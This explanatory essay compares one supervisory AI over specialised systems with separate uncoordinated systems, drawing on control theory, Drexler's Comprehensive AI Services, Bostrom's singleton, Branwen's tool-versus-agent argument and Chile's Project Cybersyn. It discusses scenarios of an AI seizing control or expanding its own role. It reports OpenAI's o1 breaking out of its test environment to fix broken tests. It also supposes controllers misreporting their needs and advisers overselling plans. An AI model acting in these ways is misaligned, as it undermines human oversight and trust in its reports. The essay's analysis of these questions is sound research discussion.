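# One supervisory AI over many specialised systems, or many specialised systems without one

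## What a supervisory AI is, and what separate systems are

A supervisory AI directs other automatic systems, each of which does one bounded job. These systems may time the lights at a road junction, bid for electricity or keep a boiler at a set temperature. The supervisor sets their targets, assigns them work or overrules them, but does none of their jobs itself. Separate systems have no supervisor and instead rely on fixed rules, direct messages or markets to avoid interfering with one another.

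A city might have one AI that times its traffic signals, another that buys electricity on the regional power market for the local utility, and a third that runs a factory on the edge of town. They affect one another a little. The factory's evening shift puts lorries on the road and load on the grid, and a jump in the power price makes that shift expensive. The city and the two companies could put a supervisory AI above all three, with authority to move the shift, hold back the lorries and change the electricity bids together. Or they could keep the three systems separate, with the power price as almost the only information passing between them.

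The same choice comes up inside each of the three. The signal system has a controller at each of its hundreds of junctions, and the factory has one on every furnace and pump. An AI or automatic controller that does one bounded job is a specialised unit, whatever its size, so the question of whether a group of units needs a supervisor can come up at any scale.

### Four degrees of supervision

The weakest form of supervision is to watch and veto. Each unit acts on its own, and the supervisor blocks certain actions, such as a green light that would send more cars onto a full bridge. Control theorists have a mathematical version of this, in which the supervisor observes a stream of events and can prevent some of them to keep the system out of trouble, but cannot make any event happen.

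A supervisor goes further when it adjusts setpoints, the target values, such as temperatures, that low-level controllers have to hold. For example, the supervisor might lower a target from 180 degrees to 175, while the controller goes on opening and closing the valve as before. If the supervisor fails, the controller can keep holding the last target it received, which is one reason industrial plants favour this arrangement.

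A supervisor that assigns tasks decides what each unit works on. The most common new example is the orchestrator, a language model that splits a job, hands the parts to other agents (AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal) and combines their results. In the centralised designs surveyed in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), all the agents send information to one orchestrator, which works out the next step and sends out new instructions. This makes plans consistent, but it also creates a single point of failure, and a bottleneck as the number of agents grows. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the case for accepting these drawbacks: when many agents deal with each other as equals, they can drift off the task, duplicate work or switch back and forth between rival plans.

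The strongest power a supervisor can have is choosing the system's goals, such as whether the signals should favour buses over cars, or whether the factory should give up output to save electricity. A supervisor can veto, set targets and hand out tasks while people still choose the goals, and an engineer can then check a setpoint against the goal people stated. If the supervisor chooses the goal, the engineer has to judge the goal as well as the setpoint, and may not learn that the goal has changed.

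Real systems mix these powers. Many of the agent systems surveyed by Qi and colleagues plan centrally and leave execution to the agents below. A supervisor may also set targets for one unit while only monitoring another.

### Three kinds of separate systems

Specialised units without a common supervisor can be entirely unconnected. *Partitioning techniques for non-centralized predictive control* (Riccardi, Laurenti and De Schutter, 2025) surveys methods for controlling networks too large for one central controller, such as power grids, water systems and motorways. It uses "decentralised" for controllers that exchange no information. Each controller treats whatever its neighbours do as a disturbance, which the designer generally assumes will stay within known bounds. This arrangement protects privacy and leaves no messages for an attacker to corrupt, but it depends heavily on that assumption.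 An earlier survey, *Multi-Agent Model Predictive Control* (2009), states that purely separate control is possible only when the parts are independent of each other or the designer assumes that they are.

Units can also use "distributed" control, in which neighbouring controllers share their measurements or predicted actions and each adjusts its own plan in response. For linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes, Riccardi and colleagues report that this can perform nearly as well as one central controller with far less computing time. It can therefore run in real time on networks where central control could not.

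Prices need even less contact. The units learn nothing about one another, only what a scarce resource costs at the moment. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026) describes a small working version, for a team of AI agents that share one radio link:

1. In each time slot the base station broadcasts a price, in 8 bits.
2. Each agent works out what is worth sending at that price and returns a 16-bit request, which includes how valuable the data are for the capacity they take up.
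3. The station grants the requests in decreasing order of value for as long as they fit.
4. If the agents asked for more than the link can carry, the station raises the price for the next slot. If they asked for less, it lowers the price.

The designers also tried a central method, in which every agent reported all its relevant options and the station computed the best allocation for the whole team. It used more control signalling than it saved, and they dropped it.

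The base station could be called a supervisor, since it sits in the middle and vetoes requests when the link is full, but it never tells an agent what to send. In a market with many traders, the price can emerge from their bids without such a station, but machines sharing one cable or radio channel usually need some component that adds up the demand and announces a price. The line between a supervisor and separate systems is blurred here, so it is useful to ask which decisions the central component makes and which it leaves to the units.

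### Coupling and near-decomposability

How much this matters depends on coupling, the degree to which one unit's best action depends on what another unit does. Two traffic signals a hundred metres apart are tightly coupled because the queue at one can block the other, while signals at opposite ends of the city are hardly coupled at all. Coupling comes from the road or the grid, so it exists whether or not the controllers exchange messages. Riccardi and colleagues therefore draw their networks with two sets of lines, one for physical effects and one for information. A supervisor has nothing to coordinate where there is no coupling, though it may still catch faults.

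Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described in 1962 a structure that keeps coupling manageable. He called it near-decomposability, meaning that interactions within the parts of a system are much stronger than interactions between the parts. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room even out after several hours, while the rooms still differ from each other. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Simon generalised that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and is affected only by their aggregate behaviour over long ones. Once a room has settled, for example, one thermometer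 describes it as well as a thermometer in every cubicle would. Nothing directs the heat in the building, which shows that a system can have parts within parts without a supervisor.

A supervisor over a nearly decomposable system has an easy job, because one summary figure from each unit, read occasionally, contains almost everything it can use. It can also add little, because the units have already settled most of what matters by the time the figures arrive. If every unit instead depends strongly on all the others, a supervisor could add a great deal, but only if it took in the details of every unit as fast as the units act.

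Designers use the idea to decide where to put the boundaries between units, placing them where the coupling is weak. *Coalitional Control* (2025) describes a two-layer scheme of this kind, in which subsystems within a tightly coupled cluster exchange information at every time step and the clusters communicate with each other less often. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves it quickly for all large networks.

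Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, though he allowed that people may fail to notice the other kind. He also pointed out that most industries deal heavily with only a few others, but household consumption is an exception because it has strong links to nearly all of them. A shared resource links machines in the same way, so two otherwise unrelated controllers become coupled when they draw on the same cable.

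### Two ovens on one power line

Suppose a bakery has a bread oven and a pastry oven, each with its own controller. The bread oven runs best on 10 kilowatts and the pastry oven on 6, but the line that feeds them can carry only 12. Each oven's loss is the square of the difference between the power it receives and the power it needs, since too much heat ruins a batch just as too little does.

If neither controller takes account of the other, together they draw 16 kilowatts and overload the line. The simplest fixed rule is an equal split of 6 kilowatts each. The pastry oven then has the power it needs, but the bread oven is 4 kilowatts short, which gives a loss of 16.

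A supervisor that knows both needs can do better. The ovens will be 4 kilowatts short in total however the power is divided. Because the loss grows with the square of each shortfall, two shortfalls of 2 do less harm than one of 4. The supervisor therefore assigns 8 kilowatts to the bread oven and 4 to the pastry oven. The loss is 2² + 2² = 8, the lowest possible with 12 kilowatts.

Now take the supervisor away and charge each oven 4 per kilowatt, in the same units as the loss. Each controller is free to choose, and it minimises its own loss plus its bill. For the bread oven that means finding the x that minimises (10 − x)² + 4x. An extra kilowatt is worth buying as long as it cuts the loss by more than 4. At the margin the saving is twice the remaining gap, so the controller stops buying when the gap is 2. The pastry oven's controller reaches the same point by the same reasoning. They draw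 8 and 4, exactly as under the supervisor. (The payments move money from one account to another and ruin no bread, so they do not count towards the loss.)

Direct messages between the controllers would also work. If each controller sends the other its demand, and both follow the rule of cutting their own demand by half the excess, each cuts its demand by 2 kilowatts and the result is again 8 and 4 kilowatts.

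Finally, suppose the supervisor has the two ovens' needs swapped, perhaps because it is using yesterday's baking schedule. It sends 4 kilowatts to the bread oven, which is 6 too few, and 8 to the pastry oven, which is 2 too many, so it overheats. The loss is 36 + 4 = 40.

| Arrangement | Bread oven | Pastry oven | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 10 | 6 | 16 | line overloads |
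| Equal split | 6 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| Well-informed supervisor | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Price of 4 per kilowatt | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Messages, shared cut | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Supervisor with the needs reversed | 4 | 8 | 12 | 40 |

Coordination, then, is different from central control. The line fails unless the ovens are coordinated, but three quite different arrangements coordinate them equally well. A supervisor with the right figures halves the loss from a crude equal split, while one with the wrong figures makes that loss two and a half times as large. If the line could carry 16 kilowatts, the ovens would no longer affect one another, and even the best supervisor would add nothing.

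### What the supervisor or the price-setter has to know

The mix-up that lost the supervisor 32 points would do no harm under a price. If the two needs were swapped and the price stayed at 4, each controller would still choose correctly, because it knows its own need and the price-setter doesn't have to. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about whole economies, that much useful knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot.

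But somebody has to find the price of 4. The usual method, described in *Market Mechanisms with Non-Price-Taking Agents* (2011), is to start at any price and change it until total demand equals the amount available. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (Dirza, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this, in which the new price is the old price plus K times the excess demand, but never less than zero. The designer picks the number K, and the price-setter needs to know only the total drawn.

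If the bakery's price starts at zero and K is 0.5, the price rises through 2, 3 and 3.5 towards 4, and demand falls from 16 kilowatts to 14, 13 and 12.5. The line stays overloaded throughout this adjustment. If K is 2, the price jumps to 8, demand falls to 8 kilowatts, the price drops back to zero, and the cycle repeats forever. The same oscillation can occur among software agents that bid for computing capacity, according to *Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information* (2025). If K is 1, the price goes straight to 4, but choosing that value requires knowing in advance how strongly the ovens respond to a price.

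Dirza and colleagues saw the overload in a simulation of three houses heated from one solar battery, with a cap on their total power. Each house's loss was the square of the gap between its actual and desired temperatures. Both prices and direct allocation eventually settled at the right answer, but under prices the houses went over the cap several times because the price changed more slowly than the heaters did. Direct allocation always kept to the cap, though its controllers reacted too aggressively when the researchers tuned them to respond at a similar speed. They also tried a mixture, with prices for ordinary running and an override that cuts one house's heating whenever the total goes over the cap. The override reduces the breaches but cannot rule them out.

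Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) argued that prices have no general advantage over orders. Setting the right price at the first attempt takes the same information as setting the right quantity, and with full knowledge the two give identical results. The results can differ when the centre is unsure. Suppose the bread oven's need rises to 12 and nobody tells the centre. The old orders of 8 and 4 still fit the line, and the loss is 20, close to the best possible 18. The old price of 4 now leads to draws of 10 and 4, which overload the line. Weitzman's own example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them wastes money, because some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price risks disaster if too few planes turn up. He also observed that private companies almost never run their internal affairs by prices, and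 that Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale and gone back to ordinary planning. That evidence is about human managers half a century ago, but it counts against the idea that prices work better wherever they are available.

All of this assumes that reports are honest. Suppose the pastry oven's controller, built to minimise its own loss, reports a need of 10. The supervisor receives two equal reports and sends 6 to each oven. The pastry oven's loss falls from 4 to zero, while the bread oven's rises from 4 to 16. Prices don't fully solve this problem, because a unit that makes up a large share of demand can shift the price by misstating what it would buy.

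*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies this problem in companies. In its model, two division managers each know their own local conditions, and their decisions have to suit those conditions and also fit each other. Either the managers talk to each other and each decides, or both report to a headquarters that decides for them. If the divisions are similar and their interests are sufficiently aligned, leaving the decisions with the managers always works better, even when coordination is very important. The more coordination matters, the more the managers expect headquarters to impose a compromise, so they exaggerate more and headquarters learns less. When they deal with each other directly, a greater need for coordination makes them more willing to listen, so they exaggerate less. Headquarters always learns at least as much from the managers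 as they learn from each other, but the difference shrinks towards zero as coordination becomes more important, and the managers still have the advantage of knowing their own conditions.

How far this carries over to machines depends on who owns them. A bakery that owns both ovens can program the controllers to report truthfully, which removes the difficulty. The city's signals, the utility's trading system and the factory have three different owners, so a supervisor above them would have to rely on what each owner let its system report.

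## Drexler's forecast of separate AI services, and the case for one agent in charge

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI systems would stay specialised. He forecast that AI would keep growing as a range of services, each built for a bounded task, until together they could do anything a general intelligence could do. He called this end point Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

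Drexler was arguing against a view of AI centred on a self-improving machine, which could in principle direct everything from traffic lights to power stations. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at intellectual work could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, Drexler's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put a self-improving machine of this kind at the centre of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

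People on both sides tend to treat several separate claims as one. Even if a supervisor would be useful, it might not be a single agent with goals of its own. And even a single agent might have no reason to operate across domains as unrelated as traffic, trading and furnaces.

### Services, and the automation of making them

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. It delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. His favourite example is translation, where the job ends once the system has produced the translated text. A very good translator might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but developers who train it for quality and efficiency will focus all that knowledge on the sentence being translated. Planning for next year would only waste computing time. He compares this to vehicle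 design, where tuning a racing car for speed doesn't also make it able to carry a busload of passengers.

Drexler expects such services to come from automating AI research. That research consists of human tasks, so if AI can automate human tasks bit by bit, it can automate AI research bit by bit, and each gain speeds up the next. By 2017 researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs, though people still had to define which designs the programs could consider. The premise that AI can automate any human task is a large one, but Good and Bostrom also start from it. Unlike them, Drexler expects the feedback loop to run through many separate tools. Designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and laying out chips are loosely coupled jobs, so a different tool can do each one and no tool has to rewrite itself.

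Keeping development apart from use also has practical advantages. The maker of self-driving cars can pool the experience of a whole fleet, millions of miles a day, train one new version centrally, and test it before sending it out. Each car then drives itself, with no common supervisor on the road. But because all the cars receive the same version, a mistake in it affects all of them at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and separate AI services would be exposed to it wherever many of them came from one developer.

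### General capability as a property of the collection

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a surface and the services as tiles that cover parts of it. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a task that no existing service can do. When a request falls in a gap, a service that develops other services makes a new tile. The first customer has to wait, and somebody has to pay for data and training, but later customers can use the new service immediately. In this picture, general intelligence is the ability to keep filling gaps, which no single service has.

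To send each request to the right tile, Drexler suggests a method that was already common in machine learning. It describes every task and every service by a list of numbers and looks for the closest match. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which scales each list to length one, multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose the lists have only two entries, one for images and one for language, and a tourist wants a photographed menu translated, a task at (0.6, 0.8). An image labeller at (1, 0) scores 0.6 and a text translator at (0, 1) scores 0.8. A service for translating street signs, at (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the program chooses it. Real systems use tens to thousands of entries. By 2018 the retailer Alibaba was using such a search to recommend products, with billions of items and customers.

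A component that hands out tasks in this way is already a supervisor, and Drexler says that some services will exist to coordinate others. He identifies one in a 2017 translation system, where a managing component passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts started out alike and developed different specialities during training. The forecast allows for many supervisors but leaves out a general agent with broad aims of its own.

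Drexler's reason is close to Simon's point about near-decomposability. A company that runs a chemical plant employs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who talk to customers, and none of them would do better by merging their daily work with the others'. Managing them also takes knowledge, most of it different from theirs.

The tile picture is weakest where tasks affect each other. A matching program could find an excellent controller for each of two bakery ovens, and the ovens could still overload the line they share. Drexler answers that coordination can be another service. That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the tile picture alone how much supervision a tightly coupled system needs.

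### Why agents would be optional

Drexler's definition of a service includes software that acts, such as a program that drives a car to an address its passenger chose, and he expects many bounded agents of this sort. He doubts the need for what he calls an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, a single system that pursues open-ended goals in the world while improving itself.

People who expect such an agent usually argue either that self-improving AI will become one or that one would be too valuable to forgo. Drexler uses his account of automated research to dispute the idea that self-improvement requires one. On value, he argues that customers pay for spacecraft designs, proofs and medical care, and that a collection of services could supply all of these if it included the service of developing new ones. A single agent would still have to plan, test and check, and its owners would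 find it harder to see how it did so. With separate services, they can compare rival proposals or have one system look for faults in another's plan.

A group of highly rational AIs would not necessarily amount to a single agent, although some of Drexler's opponents had assumed it would. They relied on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if to maximise the average value of some numerical score, called a utility function. The theorem applies to only one chooser at a time. There is no standard method for adding up the scores of several choosers, and game theory has many examples of rational players reaching one outcome when they would all prefer another. Drexler adds that a client can take a question to one service and then to its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were a single entity.

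This shows that separate services don't automatically become a single agent, but it doesn't show that they can't, and Drexler doesn't claim that it does. He expects unwelcome interactions between services to be routine, takes seriously the chance that some combinations will start to behave like an agent, and sees no sharp line between a safe set of services and an unsafe agent. He thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless somebody prevents it, because so many want to. His forecast is mainly that such agents aren't needed and that the services can come first, so they would be available to help people contain whatever agents follow.

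### Planning as a service

Planning is the part of the forecast that comes nearest to a supervisor's work, and Drexler deals with it by taking it apart. His example is an AI system for engineering design:

1. One service talks with the client and turns wishes and sketches into a rough concept.
2. Another turns the concept into a formal specification, and the client can revise it.
3. A third group of services proposes designs, simulates them, scores them against the objectives and tries again.
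4. The designs that pass go on to comparison with rival designs, and only then does anyone consider building one.

Human engineers divide the work in much the same way. None of the listed services is responsible for getting the design built, so none gains by pushing for that.

An adviser might still try to steer the person it advises. To avoid this, Drexler proposes building it to maximise the result on condition that the client accepts its plan. Suppose plan A would be worth 100 if the client followed it, but the client is only 50% likely to do so, while plan B would be worth 80 and the client is 90% likely to follow it. An adviser built simply to maximise expected results compares 50 with 72 and recommends B. Worse, it can raise the expected result by making a plan sound better than it is. Drexler's adviser compares 100 with 80, recommends A, and gains nothing by overselling either plan.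 Drexler concedes that competition may work against the proposal, because developers who sell advice also profit when the advice is appealing.

Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. In missile guidance and high-speed trading, a person is too slow, and whoever insists on human control loses. Strategy allows more time. The United States has spent decades planning a nuclear strategy that provides for an immediate counterstrike, so slow deliberation and fast response can be combined. He argues that an AI system able to make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and that senior people will prefer to make the choice themselves.

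Much of a supervisor's work falls between those cases. A supervisor that coordinates a city's lorries, factory shifts and electricity bids might make 60 decisions an hour, and a person who needs three minutes to examine each can check only 20. The city could approve the rest unread, or it could approve a policy in advance and let the supervisor apply it. Drexler favours advance approval where time is short. But a system that applies a standing policy across the city is still a supervisor with a good deal of authority, even if people wrote the policy. Drexler's argument leaves the choice of goals to people, but it gives little reason to expect that they will keep making the lower-level decisions.

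### The singleton

Central control is strongest when nobody can overrule it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territorial allocation.

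A dominant AI would count as a singleton, but so would a world democracy, a tyranny or a set of global norms with the means to enforce them. According to the *Singleton* entry in the reference pages of the forum LessWrong, a singleton also need not manage the details and could allow diverse forms of organisation within its domain. For example, traffic signals and power markets might run as before under an agency that intervened only against threats. However, an AI that ran every machine in one city would not be a singleton if a national government could switch it off.

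The argument for a singleton is that it could prevent conflict between powers. States and companies may all want to avoid an arms race but be unable to trust one another, and an agency above them could stop the race. This argument does support central authority across unrelated domains, since a threat can come from any of them. But enforced norms could prevent conflict as well as a single mind could, and the benefit would not depend on who ran systems such as traffic lights.

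Separate AI services would give way to one agent in charge only through an intelligence explosion. One system would have to improve so much faster than its rivals that it could do things nobody else could, and then use that lead to keep them down. Drexler replies that an ability that is enormous by present standards gives its owner no special power if everyone else has something comparable by then. He adds that a world with good AI services could prepare its defences before any dangerous agent appeared. He also lists obstacles to building an AI to run the world according to human values: nobody can define those values in a way that would be generally accepted, nobody would trust the machine, and powerful states would act to stop it. Of these, only resistance from powerful states would hinder an AI that seized control, since it would need neither an agreed definition nor anyone's trust.

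Much therefore depends on how evenly the capability spreads. Drexler concedes that if progress becomes very fast and depends on private tools, wide gaps could open between the leading developer and the rest. He adds that this would change who holds the capability, but not necessarily how the work is divided. That may be true, but it is less reassuring than he suggests, because a company that controls thousands of separate, well-bounded services could dominate its rivals about as thoroughly as one with a single giant agent.

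### Do systems that act outcompete systems that advise?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen opposes keeping AI in an advisory role. A "tool AI" only computes, and people approve and carry out any actions based on its answers. An "agent AI" acts by itself and learns by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting according to the reward. Branwen argues that tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents, because every problem is fundamentally a reinforcement-learning problem. Even a system that only makes predictions must choose what to examine next and how long to keep thinking, and it can learn to choose better.

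The efficiency argument for agents is strong, because an agent can carry a job through without waiting for a person to approve each step. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI laboratories are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

The claim about intelligence is less secure. Language models got much of their ability from predicting text that people had already written, without acting in the world. One can see the resulting systems as a large predictor that does most of the reasoning, with a thinner layer on top that acts. Developers have since added a lot of training by trial and reward, so it's still unclear how much of later systems' ability comes from that training and how much from prediction.

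If Branwen is right on every count, a signal controller that changes the lights itself will beat one that sends suggestions to an engineer, but it doesn't follow that the same controller should also run the power station. A thousand specialised units that each act on their own would fit his argument completely, and Drexler's services already include units like that. Branwen's argument does weaken Drexler's hope that people will go on choosing from menus, at least wherever a competitor has stopped doing so.

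A shorter post, *Tools want to become agents*, gives a reason why a planner's role might expand. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources. The AI is one of those resources, and may be the most effective, so the best plan is likely to use it. If a mayor asks for the cheapest way to cut congestion, the answer might be to let the planner run the signals, then schedule the freight, then set the factory's shifts.

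This argument comes closer than the others for central control to explaining why an agent would move from one domain into the next. Coupling between domains limits how far it would go. Taking over the factory would reduce congestion only as far as the factory causes it, and taking over the utility's bond trading wouldn't help at all. A very broad goal would weaken that limit, because almost anything can contribute to "make the city prosper". The mayor also has to accept the plan, and could ask for plans that leave the planner out. The post itself presents the argument as fairly weak.

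### What general-purpose language models changed

In 2019 Drexler treated narrow systems as the norm in AI. The networks that recognised faces were different from those that classified other images, and neither could translate. He expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean.

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. Four years later, a single model could translate, summarise, write computer code and answer medical questions. A general model that takes over the specialists' work is a third outcome, distinct from specialists with a supervisor and specialists without one, and it leaves fewer units to coordinate in those jobs.

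In 2023, Drexler thought his abstract picture still fitted quite well and that people were so far living in a world of AI services, but he conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had supposed. One system could evidently perform a wide range of functions, which weakened his argument about complexity "significantly (but not decisively)". He also worried that a model able to imitate all sorts of human characters could act out the worst of them. His case therefore depends less on the difficulty of building a general agent and more on the claim that customers don't need one. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable, or safer, than a well-organised set of task-focused agents, though he now expected people to build powerful single agents anyway.

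Drexler felt he had been right on one point. Generality turned out to make specialisation easier, because developers can fit a general model to a role with some extra training or just written instructions. The same model can fill hundreds of roles.

It matters a lot whether those roles share only a model or also a running system. Suppose the city, the utility and the factory all license the same language model. Each copy has its own data and instructions and no information about what the others are doing, so the three remain separate systems that still coordinate mainly through the power price. They have the fleet's weakness, though, since a flaw in the model can show up in all three on the same day. If one running system handled all three jobs, with a shared memory and authority over each, it would be a single agent across unrelated domains. General models make such a system much easier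 to build, but they aren't a reason to build it, because one model can do several jobs even if those jobs don't affect each other.

General models have also taken over some kinds of specialist work more than others. Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, compares models by their number of parameters, the values that are adjusted during training. The strongest general models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. The strongest models for vision and speech recognition have about 2 billion or fewer, and those for controlling robots have about 100 million or fewer. A specialised model can therefore still be small and perform well, at least outside language.

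### Specialists under a general orchestrator

The same essay contains an economic argument for a return to specialists. The computing needed to train a model is proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training text, and developers get the best results when they increase both in proportion. The cost of training therefore grows with the square of the model's size, so a model one tenth as large costs one hundredth as much to train. The budget for one model of 500 billion parameters would pay for 100 models of 50 billion. The last column below follows from the same assumptions.

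| Models for one budget | Parameters in each | Parameters in total | Training text in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion | 1 |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5,000 billion | 10 times as much |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50,000 billion | 100 times as much |

In total, the smaller models can hold 10 to 100 times as much information and, for each dollar, answer 10 to 100 times as many requests. But as the last column shows, the specialists together need far more text, and if they reuse the same text they will largely learn the same things. *Orchestrating Intelligence* grants that specialisation also has difficulties beyond computing. Cardiologists know which heart data matter but seldom know how to train a model, and the people who train models don't know cardiology, so it has been easier to spend money on one model that learns everything. Drexler expects this to change as AI systems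 take over the coordination and help experts build their own models.

The general model would then become the orchestrator, specialising in coordination. His example is Biomni, built at Stanford, in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Such a system resembles what others call patchwork AGI, the hypothesis that general capability will first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general alone. It differs in having a fairly general model at the centre. Experiments can test whether such teams do better than one capable agent working alone.

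The emphasis has shifted considerably since 2019, when the supervisor was one service among many. It is now at the centre of the forecast, though its scope is still limited. Biomni coordinates biomedical tools because a single research question may need several of them. The economics of training would encourage using the same language model to direct tools in a hospital and in a steelworks, but they give no reason for one orchestrator to direct the hospital and the steelworks together.

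*Orchestrating Intelligence* acknowledges a new risk that an orchestrator with very little ability of its own could direct enormous AI resources, and that authorities looking for large, powerful models might overlook it. Limits on computing power would also restrain developers less if many small models could replace a big one. But people can intervene at the connections between the parts, by restricting what the orchestrator knows, deciding which specialists it may call on, and watching the requests it sends.

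All of this relies on each part keeping to its task, and Drexler's critics have a good counterexample. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment during an evaluation in order to fix broken tests. The page argues from this case that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wishing it, because training for effectiveness tends to produce systems that behave more like agents. The model wasn't pursuing a grand plan, which fits Drexler's view that a well-trained system has no use for one. But it went outside its environment to reach even a narrow goal, so an orchestrator that passes narrow tasks to a hundred specialists would have to limit how they carry out those tasks as well as what they aim for.

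## Project Cybersyn: an attempt to supervise a national industry from one room

Drexler gives no strong reason for one supervisor to direct unrelated industries together. Chile's government had a simple one in 1971, because it had just taken ownership of many of them. Through Project Cybersyn, it tried to monitor factories across the country from the capital, Santiago, using one computer, a network of teleprinters and a room full of screens. Officials would do the supervising, helped by statistical forecasting programs much simpler than today's AI. But the designers had to decide when a supervisor should step in and when it should leave a unit alone, and a supervisory AI would face the same choice.

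Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidency in 1970. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. It put in its own managers, called interventors, and divided these posts equally among the parties of the ruling coalition, whether or not each had enough competent people. Drawing on letters, reports and interviews, the historian Eden Medina notes in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) that fewer than a quarter of the firms the state took over in the first year had been on its list of firms to take over, partly because workers sometimes seized their factories against Allende's wishes.

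Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post in CORFO, the state agency in charge of nationalisation. In July 1971 he wrote for advice to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) to company management. Beer arrived in Santiago that November.

### One computer and 400 telex machines

Beer could get time on only one mainframe computer, but the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage. These machines send typed messages over telephone lines and similar links. Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from her later book, that he therefore designed a communications network with a single computer attached.

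The network, Cybernet, would connect every nationalised firm to the capital. Beer's early reports described real-time control, but each firm could send its figures only once a day. Engineers visited the plants, drew flow charts of the work and picked about five critical variables to follow, such as the energy or raw materials a plant used. They also tracked the share of workers absent each day, as a measure of "social unease".

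A suite of programs called Cyberstride would then compare each figure with its normal range and discard the ordinary ones. It used Bayesian forecasting, which revises the probability of each explanation as new data arrive. Suppose a mill that normally weaves 1,000 metres of cloth a day reports 900. That could be a bad day, a lasting drop or the start of a decline. Two more reports of 900 would make a lasting drop more likely, while reports of 800 and then 700 would suggest a decline. Beer hoped managers could act on such a trend before it became a crisis.

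The third part, CHECO, was a simulator of the whole economy that let officials test a policy before adopting it. They would meet in the fourth part, the operations room, where seven chairs faced inwards and wall screens showed the state of each industry. Beer had the designers replace the keyboard with large buttons because he expected that the men in the chairs couldn't type. He also said he wanted workers' committees to be able to use the room one day.

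### When a problem moves up a level

If a factory's figure went out of range, Cyberstride would warn only the factory's interventor, who then had a fixed time to deal with it however he liked. If the figure was still abnormal after that, the warning would go to the committee for that branch of industry, such as textiles. An unsolved problem could then go up to CORFO's general management, then to a meeting in the operations room, and finally to the agency's senior management. Managers call this supervision by exception.

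Passing up only the problems that lower levels don't fix in time lets a few people watch many units. Suppose 100 factories each send five figures a day and one figure in 20 is abnormal, which produces 25 warnings. If the factories fix four-fifths of the problems in time, five warnings go on to the committees. If the committees also fix four-fifths, one of the day's 500 figures reaches general management.

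Beer argued that the rule left factories with almost complete control of their own operations, while still letting people above them intervene when something was seriously wrong. The balance depended on the recovery time, which his team would set separately for each firm, a task he called "designing freedom". If the time was too short, the committee would hear about every broken loom, and if it was too long, a mill's troubles could stop the clothing factories that relied on its cloth.

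The rule works best when a fault stays in the factory where it started, because the delay then harms only that factory. When factories depend closely on each other, the damage spreads during the delay. The rule can also miss a problem that doesn't show up in any single factory's figures, like the overload on the bakery's power line when both ovens draw their normal power.

Beer's model, which he based on the human nervous system, also limited autonomy. It allowed for sacrificing one division's needs to those of others, and he thought only the top level could settle such conflicts. Factories could choose their methods as long as they stayed within ranges that somebody else had approved.

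### What the team built and what the government used

In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, her book on the project, Medina (2011) concludes that Chile never completely implemented the system. Its four parts were at very different stages when the project ended.

| Part | Intended use | State by September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Daily figures from every nationalised firm | In regular use |
| Cyberstride | Spotting abnormal figures and warning the factory first | Running on some firms' data, without the planned sequence of warnings |
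| CHECO | Trying out economic policies | Experimental |
| Operations room | Meetings on problems that lower levels had not solved | Prototype, never operational |

Allende told Congress in May 1973 that Cybersyn included 26.7% of the nationalised industries, which together brought in half of the sector's revenue. This was more than 100 firms, but the count included any firm that had joined "to some degree", so many may have done little more than send figures.

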